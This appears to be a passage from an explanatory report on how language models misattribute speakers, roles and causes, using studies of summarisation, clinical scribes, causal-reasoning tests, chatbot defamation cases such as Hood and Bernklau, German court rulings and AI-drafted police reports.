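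Models also add things that nobody said but that the conversation seems to imply. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found that GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, both from 2023, often made plausible inferences that the conversation didn't fully support. Older summarisation models didn't do this, so the researchers added a category, "Contextual Inference", to their list of errors. Suppose Lim asks, "Is Brandt still in the pharmacy?" A summary might say that Lim wanted Brandt to check the dose. That is a sensible guess, but Lim never stated that intention, and it could matter a good deal in an investigation.

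### How well model judges find these errors

*DIAL-SUMMER* also tests four language models as judges. Each judge received the definition of an error, some examples, the conversation and the summary, and had to decide which sentences contained that error. The scores below are for whole summaries and average the share of faulty summaries the judge caught and the share of correct ones it passed, so guessing would score about 50%.

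| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Wrong linking | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |

A judge that scores 70% can still be wrong about most of the summaries it flags. For example, a judge that catches 60% of the misattributions and wrongly flags 20% of the correct summaries would score 70%. If one summary in ten contained a misattribution, that judge would flag 24 summaries out of every 100, and only 6 of those flags would be right. Newer models may well do better, but only GPT-5 was much better than chance on all three types.

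### AI-written clinical notes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. These products combine the two stages, and naming the wrong speaker is especially serious because notes commonly separate what the patient reports from what the clinician finds. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that crediting a patient's symptom to the clinician turns a complaint into a finding. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, adds that a clinician's question can become something the patient reported, and a relative's illness can become the patient's own. Such errors are hard to spot because the note may still read naturally.

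Clinicians do find these errors in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used a commercial scribe called Abridge. Several described drafts that included the words of a relative, interpreter or staff member who was in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy for a different patient, because a nurse had come in to ask about it. One clinician complained that a draft presented the clinician's own diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

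These interviews show what goes wrong but not how often. The best available count is in *One note in three* (2026). Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note for possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute the more important ones, and a third model decided where they disagreed. This left 618 verified findings, with at least one in 31% of the notes.

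Of the 618 findings, 28 (4.5%) came from a search for statements credited to the wrong person or source, and 37 (6.0%) came from a search for wrong doses and measurements. Misattribution was therefore nearly as common in these notes as that kind of number error. Both counts are rough because different searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

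The 4.5% is also a narrow count. Fox and colleagues grouped all the findings by subject, and several other groups also involved who did, observed or said something.

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The clinician "examines" a patient over the telephone |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed that day |
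| Invented advice and denials | 20 | 8 | The clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note says this clinician explained them |
| Family history given to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | The grandmother's cancer becomes the mother's |

Together these groups contain 18% of the findings, though not all of them are strictly role errors. The first two resemble viewpoint distortion, because the note records a patient's description of a rash as something the clinician saw, or a plan as something already done. Such a note can mislead the next doctor, who has good reason to trust a colleague's examination more than a description over the telephone. All 18 findings in the last group came from one product's note on one consultation, which shows how unevenly these errors can occur.

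The totals also depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Two clinicians checked 33 of the verified findings and upheld all but one, which suggests that few are false alarms. But the reviewing models were told to reject a possible error if they could reasonably defend the text. On a sample of 1,295 possible errors, Claude Opus 5 accepted 9% under those instructions and 79% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The shares for each type of error also changed, so the 4.5% for wrong people and sources, measured under the strict standard, could differ under another.

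## Reversed and invented causes

A summary can name everyone correctly and credit each act to the right person but still be wrong about why something happened. There are several kinds of causal error, and a summary of the hospital story could contain three of them.

| Error | Retelling | What the source says |
|---|---|---|
| Effect given as cause | "Lim injected the morphine because Mr Osei's breathing had slowed." | The injection came first and slowed his breathing. |
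| Sequence taken for cause | "Lim's warning led Dr Hale to order the injection." | Dr Hale gave the order after the warning and in spite of it. |
| Indirect cause given as direct | "Brandt's misreading slowed Mr Osei's breathing." | Brandt's misreading put the wrong syringe on the ward. Dr Hale then ordered the injection and Lim gave it. |

The first retelling reverses cause and effect. The second invents a cause. The warning did come before the order, but "led" adds a causal link that the source rules out. The third is harder to object to because Brandt's mistake did contribute to the overdose, but the retelling omits Dr Hale and Lim, either of whom could still have prevented it.

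Sources often leave readers to infer causes. In the hospital story, the overdose slowed Mr Osei's breathing "and he spent two nights in intensive care". A summary that replaces "and" with "so" is surely right, even though the story never states that the slowed breathing put him there. The same kind of inference produces the false "led" in the table.

Hardly anyone has counted these errors in summaries. The short-story study had a "causation" label but didn't divide it further. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model answers questions about causes or picks them out of a text.

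### Stories told backwards

People usually mention a cause before its effect, so a model could often get causes right just by following the order of the text. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They had a language model make up events, arranged them at random into chains in which each event causes the next, and had the model write one sentence for each link. Some stories ran from the first cause to the final effect, while others started at the final effect and worked back. To check that the roughly 2,500 stories were clear, team members tried to reconstruct the chains in a random sample of 100 from the text alone, and got 98% right.

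In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The backward version opens with the fundraiser, which "was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event". In the second sentence, the wine tasting comes about because the exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd. No sentence mentions both the exhibition and the fundraiser, so a reader has to connect them through the wine tasting, starting from the end of the text.

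Now suppose that a model skips this work and treats whichever event it reads about first as the cause.

| Question | Correct answer | Shortcut, story told forwards | Shortcut, story told backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the exhibition cause the wine tasting? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the wine tasting cause the fundraiser? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the exhibition cause the fundraiser? | Yes | Yes | No |
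| Did the fundraiser cause the exhibition? | No | No | Yes |

A model that relies on word order gets every answer right when the story is told forward and every answer wrong when it is told in reverse. Testing only forward stories therefore can't show whether a model follows the causes or the word order.

GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards but clearly worse on those told backwards, and its accuracy fell further as the backward stories got longer. Telling it to reason step by step made little difference. Neither did showing it three solved examples first, even though one of them was told backwards. Accident reports often use the same difficult order, opening with the outcome.

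### When the story contradicts common knowledge

A model can also answer from what usually causes what instead of from the story. To test this separately, Yamin and colleagues told every story forwards and made some of the links surprising. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her good mood sharpens her thinking. The correct answer to "Did the stressful job lead to her happiness?" is yes, because it does in the story.

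Stories like that are strange, so they also used chains from CauseNet, a large database of causal claims collected from the web. They prompted the model to identify atypical links, and it flagged about 5%, including a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. They compared 100 stories that contained such a link with 100 that didn't. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for one set of stories, and they made the other set by joining the original sentences from the web. The accuracy figures below come from the paper's June 2025 revision.

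| Model | Sentences | Links | Asked directly | Step by step | From the graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | By GPT-4o | Expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | By GPT-4o | Surprising | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | From the web | Expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | From the web | Surprising | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By GPT-4o | Expected | 88.4% | 83.7% | 99.5% |
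| Llama 3.1 8B | By GPT-4o | Surprising | 61.4% | 57.9% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From the web | Expected | 81.6% | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | From the web | Surprising | 48.8% | 49.9% | 93.2% |

Both models did about as well as chance when asked directly about surprising links in web sentences. Flaws in the test may explain some of this, because the sentences joined into a chain don't always describe the same events. One chain runs from bankruptcy through bad credit and rejection to anger. In the web version, the rejection that follows from bad credit is a lender turning down a loan, but the angry person is a workplace bully embittered by a different kind of rejection. The answer key says that bankruptcy caused the anger, though "no" is arguably the more accurate answer. Accidental links like this probably look surprising more often than real ones do, so they may be more common in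 the group with the lowest scores.

The rows with GPT-4o's own sentences are more reliable because those stories are coherent. Even in those rows, surprising links cut GPT-4o's accuracy from almost 100% to 67%.

### Answering from a causal graph alone

For the last column of the table, the model reads the story and lists its events in causal order, such as "exhibition → wine tasting → fundraiser". Checking which of two events comes first in that list then gives the answer, so the model never answers the question itself. This method scored at least 93% on surprising links. In the experiment with invented events, it worked as well on backward stories as on forward ones, and its accuracy mostly held steady as the stories got longer.

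A model that answers wrongly about a story can often write out the story's causes correctly. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's direct answers about backward stories often contradicted the graph it had drawn from the same text. When they gave it the graph and the story together, the whole gain from using the graph disappeared on backward stories. They guess that drawing the full graph forces a model to work through the text, while a question about two events, with the text in view, lets it rely on the shortcut.

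This suggests that a model could get causes right in a summary by first listing the causal links, then writing the causal sentences from that list without the source in view. But the task was easier with the CauseNet stories because the prompt named all the events and specified that they formed a single chain, which an accident file doesn't do. In a chain, one of any two events always causes the other, at least indirectly, so the model only had to get the order right. The high scores don't show that it would avoid inventing causes.

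Drawing a graph also lost most of its advantage when causes branched in the CauseNet stories. In one branching story, heavy rain cuts the power and floods the streets, and the dead traffic lights and blocked roads together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o was somewhat less accurate on stories like this. Real incidents usually have branching causes too. For example, the wrong syringe and Dr Hale's order were both necessary for Mr Osei's overdose.

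### Is the weakness built in?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that models have trouble with causes because of how they predict text. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model computes the probability of each event only from that event's direct causes, written $pa(X_i)$:

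$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid pa(X_i))$$

In their example, rain makes the ground wet, and people walk carefully because the ground is wet. Once you know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help you predict how people will walk, so the causal model leaves the rain out. The language model still takes the rain into account, along with anything else that came earlier, related or not. Wu and colleagues conclude that word order, irrelevant details and the distance between cause and effect can all mislead it.

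The point about word order fits the backward stories, but this difference doesn't show that models can't identify causes. A model can predict any text word by word, including one that describes a causal chain. It can learn to ignore the rain, although predicting words doesn't guarantee that it will. The graph results also show that models from 2024 could put surprising events in the right causal order when the text was clear. Wu and colleagues allow for this, since they say that models often fail unless a text states its causes very clearly. Many real texts don't state their causes that clearly.

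### Causes the source doesn't state

Some models flag causal statements in far more passages than people do. For *PubMedCausal*, Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) had people mark every causal statement in 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts, and only 3,945 passages contained one. In the half set aside for testing, Llama-3.3-70B found 64% of the causal passages, but 70% of the passages it flagged weren't causal. A version of DeepSeek-R1 found 87%, but 77% of the passages it flagged weren't causal. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained on the other half, found 75%, and only 27% of the passages it flagged weren't causal.

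Some of those false alarms are debatable, because the annotators' agreement on which passages were causal had a kappa of only 0.48 before they settled their differences.

Unmarked causes are also easy to miss. PubMedBERT found 84% of the passages that signalled at least one cause explicitly, but only half of those that left every cause to be inferred. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) give this example of an unmarked cause: "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." They tested 13 open models and say that the models did best on causes with an explicit marker. But in their table, 12 of the 13 models were better at detecting unmarked causes within single sentences. The likely reason is that the test of marked causes included decoys such as "The cause of the rash is unknown", which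 a model that only looks for causal words would get wrong.

The form of a verb can also suggest a cause. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, used 16 short stories that linguists had written to study this in people. In one, Rob does the dishes and Alisha arranges flowers in a vase. Several sentences later, there is an unexplained loud noise. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he may still be washing them when the noise comes, and people blame the dishes more often than if he "washed" them.

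Seven models from 2024 showed the same tendency, though most blamed the dishes less often than people did. The gap was clearest for "washed", where about a third of people still blamed the dishes and the models did so far less often. The models were not necessarily more careful about inventing causes, because the question "Why was there a loud noise?" invites an explanation, and a model that didn't blame the dishes could still have blamed the vase.

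In the same study, models also made a simpler mistake. They often seemed to treat an unfinished act as finished. "Lena was running down the stairs" doesn't establish that she reached the bottom. After reading stories with sentences like this, people accepted the statement that the character had not got there in 71% of their answers, while models accepted it in 18% of theirs. In an incident file, this mistake could settle a question the source leaves open. If Lim was changing a drip when an alarm sounded, the drip might have set it off. Retelling this as "Lim changed the drip, and then the alarm sounded" changes little more than the verb but makes that seem less likely.

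### Reversed links and skipped steps

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, measured reversed and indirect causes separately. They asked 12 openly available models, including Google's Gemma 4, whether one variable from a published causal graph directly causes another. The prompts included the variables' names and, in some versions, descriptions of them, but no story.

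In a simple example of such a graph, exposure to a virus causes an infection, which causes a positive test. The statement "Exposure directly causes a positive test" leaves out the infection, and "infection directly causes exposure" reverses cause and effect. The correct answer to every question in the table is "no".

| Pair | Questions | Models answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direct link | 29,559 | 36.0% |
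| Indirect link | 161,520 | 40.0% |
| Other pairs with no direct link | 2,256,303 | 28.2% |

These models answered yes for more than a quarter of the remaining pairs (bottom row), so most of the 36% probably reflects a general tendency to see causes. Reversing a real link raises the rate by about 8 percentage points over the bottom row, and skipping a step raises it by about 12.

The models also reported high confidence in their mistakes, giving ratings of 80 or more out of 100 for 85% of the reversed links they accepted and 81% of the indirect ones. Filtering by reported confidence would therefore remove few of these mistakes. Asking the same question in five ways and keeping only the links that came up at least four times helped a little. Among the larger models, it raised the share of correct links from 25% to 33%.

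Another possible fix is to make the model choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link", so that it can't accept both directions. This didn't reliably help the four models Kumar and colleagues tested. In the largest graph, Llama-3.3-70B chose a causal direction for 91% of the pairs that had no direct link, while Phi-4 did so for 13%.

That graph strongly affects the percentages in the table because it supplied more than 80% of all the questions. Its 186 variables make 34,410 ordered pairs, which were tested across 12 models and five prompts. The variables also have code-like names that give a model little information. Still, the results from the other graphs are mostly similar. Models accepted indirect links more often than other pairs in all six graphs, and reversed links more often in five.

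Whether a cause is direct also depends on how much detail a graph includes. If "antibodies" is added between the infection and the positive test, the direct link between them becomes indirect. Some of the 40% may therefore be disagreements about how much detail to include.

### About half of reversed pairs accepted

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 causal claims from online arguments about climate change and had nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, fill in the steps between cause and effect. The models then judged each step as written and with cause and effect swapped. They accepted most steps as written, but also about half of them in reverse.

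Allein and colleagues point out that some of these pairs hold in both directions. Pollution damages trees, and losing trees leads to soil erosion, which pollutes water. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. Climate change has many such loops, so the 50% must include some correct answers.

Their test of wording avoids this problem. They changed "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?", which means the same thing, so a model that answers yes to one and no to the other has made a mistake whichever way the causation runs. On two measures that run from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (complete disagreement), the models scored 0.09 to 0.24 for the original steps and 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones.

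People also found the chains hard to judge. Ten students from a communication faculty checked 36 of them, and their agreement on whether every link was causal was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08).

### Why these rates can't be compared

Models seem to switch cause and effect much less often when they have to pick them out of a text. In tests by Anuyah and colleagues, the best model at this task, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got 45.6% of cases right, gave no answer in 35.7%, and switched cause and effect in 4.06%. Most of the rest were wrong or made-up answers.

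| Study | What the model had to work with | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Two variables, no story | Reversed direct links that models accepted | 36.0% |
| Allein and colleagues | Two events, no story | Reversed steps that models accepted | About 50% |
| Anuyah and colleagues | A passage that states a cause | Switched pairs among all outcomes, including missing answers | 4.06% |

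The first two rates come from questions that give the model a reversed causal link and ask whether it agrees, so a model guessing at random would accept about half. In the third study, the model has to identify the cause and effect itself, and it can't switch a pair it never reports. Leaving out missing answers and other mistakes therefore gives a fairer idea of the risk. When the model reported the right pair, it switched cause and effect about one time in twelve.

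$$\frac{4.06}{45.55 + 4.06} \approx 8.2\%$$

Even that figure isn't comparable with the 36%, because a passage that says "the fracture was caused by the fall" states the direction outright. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to summarising, since the model reads a text and reports what it found. But it covers only one model and mostly short passages, and its strict definition of a cause excludes statements like "scientists believe X causes Y".

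### Losing the direction when restating a link

*A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (Das, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds recurring storylines in news about immigration and gun control. The software picks out pairs of causally linked events, then gives each pair and its article to a language model, which writes a sentence about the pair. Even when the events were right, the sentence sometimes reversed or distorted the cause.

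Das and colleagues also found invented causes, especially where an article recommended a policy and the software treated the recommendation as a causal link. When several people were mentioned close together, the software sometimes attributed one person's act to another. They don't say how often any of this happened. Reviewers rated 100 of the software's sentences about 3.4 out of 4 on average and found none egregiously wrong, so serious reversals are probably uncommon.

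The way the software stores events may contribute. It reduces each event to a verb and an object, then links pairs of events with the label "causal". One entry links "exempt police" to "turn police". The source article described a New York law that failed to exempt police from a ban on certain gun magazines, which turned officers with standard weapons into criminals. The entry omits the word "failed". Another entry puts "withhold permit" before "introduce law", although the law is what withholds the permits.

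The model therefore has to go back to the article to recover the causal direction and any missing "not". It then has the full text in view again, which is similar to the condition in which Yamin and colleagues found that the graph no longer helped.

A more complete record might avoid this by listing who did what to whom and whether it actually happened, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. None of these studies tested such a format for writing summaries. For the hospital story, the record would contain "Brandt misread the prescription → Brandt sent a 15-milligram syringe". It would also contain Lim's warning and Dr Hale's order, with no arrow between them, so a model working from the record would have no reason to write that one led to the other.

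## Reporters, witnesses and victims described as the culprit

When someone asks a chatbot about a real person, the model often has no single text to retell. It answers from its training, from web pages retrieved by a search, or from both. Some people have found that chatbots named them as the culprit in a crime they had exposed, reported on or had no connection with.

These errors are harder to trace than errors in a summary because nobody can compare the answer with its source, which may be thousands of documents that the model processed months earlier. It is usually easy to establish what happened, but explanations of how the model got it wrong are mostly guesswork.

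### A whistleblower and a court reporter

Brian Hood, later mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, helped expose a foreign bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in the scandal. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that ChatGPT said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption, been convicted and gone to prison. In fact, the Supreme Court of Victoria had praised his courage.

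The scandal was real, but ChatGPT misattributed Hood's role in it, saying he had paid bribes when he had reported them. The guilty plea and the prison sentence may have been other people's or may have been invented. Sands also mentions an American case in which ChatGPT invented the whole event, so there was no role to misattribute. It made up a sexual harassment story about a law professor and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist.

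Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to demand a correction. In mid-April 2023 he was still waiting for a reply, and he never took the case to court. Wilding (2024), a media researcher in Sydney, reports that Hood was discouraged by how hard it would be to fight an American company and to prove that enough people had seen the answers to justify substantial damages.

By then, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT no longer gave the false answer. Wilding credits OpenAI with fixing the problem but doesn't explain how. The newer model may have been better, or it may have learned from the news coverage of Hood's complaint, which repeatedly called him the whistleblower. As the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge told Sands, deliberately correcting one fact is difficult because what a model has learned is spread over "huge lists of numbers". OpenAI couldn't find and delete a sentence about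 Hood, but it could block his name. Ars Technica reported in late 2024 that a filter made ChatGPT break off its answers at certain names, including "Brian Hood". Users had noticed the block on his name as early as 2023.

The German journalist Martin Bernklau had covered trials at the court in Tübingen for decades. In August 2024 he found that Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, was describing him as the culprit in cases of the kind he had written about. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, a participant in a prison escape and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. The AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* entry adds that Copilot also gave out his contact details. Microsoft removed the false answers, but they came back. Prosecutors declined to bring charges.

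Bernklau suspects that Copilot combined his name with the subjects of his articles. Bylines make this kind of mistake easy. His articles have "By Martin Bernklau" at the top but usually don't explain his connection to the events, because readers know what a byline means. German court reports also commonly shorten or omit the defendant's name, so the reporter's name can be the only full name on a page about a conviction for abuse.

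### How a name could keep the crime and lose the role

Both cases fit the same explanation:

1. Many documents mention the person close to the crime.
2. Training makes words about the crime more likely whenever the name comes up, whatever the person's part in it was.
3. The words that establish the part, such as "exposed" or "by", are fewer and leave a weaker trace.
4. When somebody asks about the person, the model brings up the crime and fills in the role that people named beside such a crime usually have, which is the culprit's.

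A rough formula shows how the last step could go wrong. Let $m(r)$ be the probability of role $r$ according to whatever the model has retained about this particular person, and $g(r)$ its probability for anyone named beside such a crime. If the answer is a mixture of the two, then

$$p(r) = \lambda\, m(r) + (1-\lambda)\, g(r)$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the model has learned more about the person. Suppose that 80% of the people named beside bribery in the news are accused of it. For a whistleblower, the model's specific knowledge would give "culprit" a probability of 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the mixture gives it 8%, but with $\lambda$ at 0.25 it gives 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a model computes anything so tidy.

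If the explanation is right, the errors should mostly affect people whom few documents describe, and they should mostly replace unusual roles with common ones. Models would often describe whistleblowers as culprits, but seldom the reverse. The two cases fit that pattern, but they would probably fit it even if the explanation were wrong, because people complain about errors that damage their reputations, as Hood and Bernklau did. A convicted fraudster whom a chatbot described as a whistleblower would have no reason to complain.

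For the same reason, such cases can't establish an error rate, however many there are. Measuring one would require a sample of people with known roles in known crimes and a count of how often a model gets each role wrong. General accuracy figures don't help much, because they don't separate wrong roles from other errors, such as wrong dates. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites one such figure, from an analysis by the startup Oumi in which Google's search overviews answered 91% of questions correctly. Most questions people put to a search engine also aren't about who committed a crime.

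The explanation also comes from reading the models' answers, not from looking inside the models. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of it, although one wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train a small model on articles about invented people, some of whom commit crimes while others report or witness them, and vary how often each name appears and how clearly the text states each person's role. If the explanation is right, the model should describe witnesses as culprits more often when most of the other people in the articles are culprits.

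Denning and colleagues found that the numbers a model uses to represent a sentence reflect its words more than who did what to whom. This is the closest existing evidence, and it makes it plausible that the words also influence the model more during training. But their experiment, like the work on binding, tested sentences the models were reading at the time, not what models remember about people from their training data.

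### The alert about Luigi Mangione

A false news alert from December 2024 looks similar but must have had a different cause. An Apple iPhone feature that condenses several notifications into one produced an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was in custody, charged with murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

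The alert identified Mangione as the shooter, as the charge against him alleged, but also identified him, instead of Thompson, as the person shot. It also misattributed the claim by presenting Apple's mistake as the BBC's reporting.

Associations from training can't explain this error, because the shooting was little more than a week old and Apple's model had to rely on the notifications. Notifications are short and often leave somebody out. For example, an invented headline like "Mangione in court over shooting" names the accused and the act but no victim. If a model turns it into a sentence with "shoots", the verb needs an object, and Mangione is the only person mentioned. This explanation is again a guess, but it would be fairly easy to check with the original notifications and the same software.

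After the BBC complained, Apple promised an update to make clearer which notifications were summaries, then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. Apple could suspend the feature because the errors came from one optional part of its software.

### The German rulings

Hood gave up before a judge could decide whether a company is liable for what its chatbot tells people. German courts have since begun to rule on that question, but none of the four rulings below involved a chatbot changing someone's role in an event, as happened to Hood and Bernklau. The table draws on the court records LG Hamburg (2025) and LG München I (2026). It also draws on accounts by the lawyers Eckert (2026, *Liability for AI*) for the Hamm case and Pfitzer (2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*) for the Aachen case.

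| Court and date | Where the text appeared | False claim | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, September 2025 | A company's account on X | An association receives state funding | Unsupported claim |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot | The clinic's two directors hold specialist titles | Unsupported claim |
| Munich, May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | Two publishers run subscription scams | Companies confused |
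| Aachen, September 2026 | Google's AI Mode | A doctor has a criminal conviction | People confused |

In all four cases, the court held the company that presented the AI's text responsible for it. The two Google cases are the most relevant here, because real accusations against one party were attached to another.

The Munich case began in January 2026, when somebody searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". Google's overview opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It then listed the typical features of the scam and what victims should do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and that warning didn't mention the publisher.

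Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the publisher's name. The association between a name and a crime can therefore come from the search query rather than from training. A model that searches for both may find some pages about the publisher and others about a scam, and combine them.

Google's response was slow. When the publishers' lawyers complained by email, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks after the first complaint Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

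### Why the Munich court held Google liable

Under German law, a search engine that only lists links is not liable for the content of the linked pages until someone points out an obvious violation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Google argued that the same rule should protect its overviews. The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement, for three main reasons. The software had reworded and reordered the material, and it had added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also check those claims by comparing the overview with its source pages, which a search engine can't do for a stranger's website.

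Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to look further. The court compared these readers to people who read only a newspaper's front page, for whom a false headline alone amounts to a false report.

Another part of the reasoning would also apply when a model changes someone's role. If the overview didn't count as Google's statement, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never accused them of anything. Bernklau was in the same position, since his articles were presumably accurate and the newspapers that printed them therefore weren't at fault.

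The ruling is an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal.

### A doctor with another man's conviction

The Aachen court followed Munich four months later. The case concerned a doctor who had left his post as professor and head of department at a university hospital in June 2026. In August a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. AI Mode, the part of Google's search in which a model writes long answers, produced what read like a news report. According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, the answer claimed that the doctor had harassed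 his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. All of this came from the case of another former senior employee of the same hospital.

The newspaper articles that AI Mode cited didn't name the doctor. If they didn't name the convicted man either, the model had a description that fitted two people, "a former professor at this hospital", and a search query that named one of them. It would have filled in the missing name much as a model working from a caption file fills in the speaker.

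The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't change that. The court then prohibited three versions of the text. It relied on the doctor's sworn statement and on its own knowledge that the criminal case had been against someone else.

According to Pfitzer, the court also thought that Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have identified the text as false. That may be true in this case, but it is a poor general test, because a model may accept a false objection as readily as a true one, and people who do have convictions also ask search engines to remove references to those convictions.

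Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable. Even a simple search for the doctor's name would have exposed the error, because the name did not appear in the cited articles. The same search would have missed the errors in Copilot's answers about Bernklau if they cited his court reports, because his name was at the top of them. Catching those errors requires checking whether the reports name him as their author or as the culprit.

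## Incident reports drafted with AI and the people who check them

A police report is often the only official record of an incident (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*). Judges rely on it to decide whether the police had good enough grounds for an arrest and whether to hold someone before trial, and lawyers on both sides use it to negotiate pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*), so in most cases no witness has to defend the report in court. Insurers and people investigating police misconduct also depend on these reports (Federation of American Scientists, *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*).

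A wrong figure in an incident report can do serious harm, but it can often be checked against a second record, such as a breath-test printout or a vehicle register. There may be no other record of who did what, and an error there can reverse the outcome. "The van pulled out and hit the cyclist" and "the cyclist pulled out and hit the van" describe the same crash at the same place and time, but a different person is liable in each.

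Role errors also lead people to fix the wrong thing. If the hospital's report on Mr Osei's overdose wrongly says that Lim misread the prescription, the hospital will probably retrain its nurses, but the misreading happened in the pharmacy and can happen there again.

### From the camera to the report

The best-known drafting tool for police is Draft One. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, and hundreds of departments use the tool. A report takes four steps:

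1. The officer's body camera records the incident.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model rewrites the transcript as a narrative and leaves some blanks for the officer to fill in.
4. The officer edits the draft, approves it and files it.

The Federation of American Scientists describes other tools that have officers type in the relevant facts or that interview them aloud. With either kind, the officer tells the software who did what, while a tool that works from a recording of the incident has to infer it from what people happened to say.

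An incident report drafted from a transcript can misstate who did what because people do many important things silently. Suppose two officers, Reyes and Cole, arrest a man. Cole handcuffs him without a word, breaking his wrist, while Reyes reads the man his rights. The transcript contains only Reyes's voice, so the draft could easily attribute the handcuffing to Reyes. It could also include only "the man was handcuffed", which is true but doesn't help an investigator find out which officer broke his wrist.

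Speech can also mislead the model. If Reyes shouts "Stop resisting!", the draft may report that the man resisted. That would present an officer's claim as an event, an error that *DIAL-SUMMER* calls viewpoint distortion. Officers could describe their actions aloud for the camera, which would help with the handcuffs but also put more of their own claims into the transcript.

The audio is often poor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that mistakes in transcribing unclear audio can compound the language model's own mistakes. In a later post, the ACLU relays reports that the technology does worse on pursuits, traffic accidents and loud scenes, where a lot happens but a microphone picks up little clear speech.

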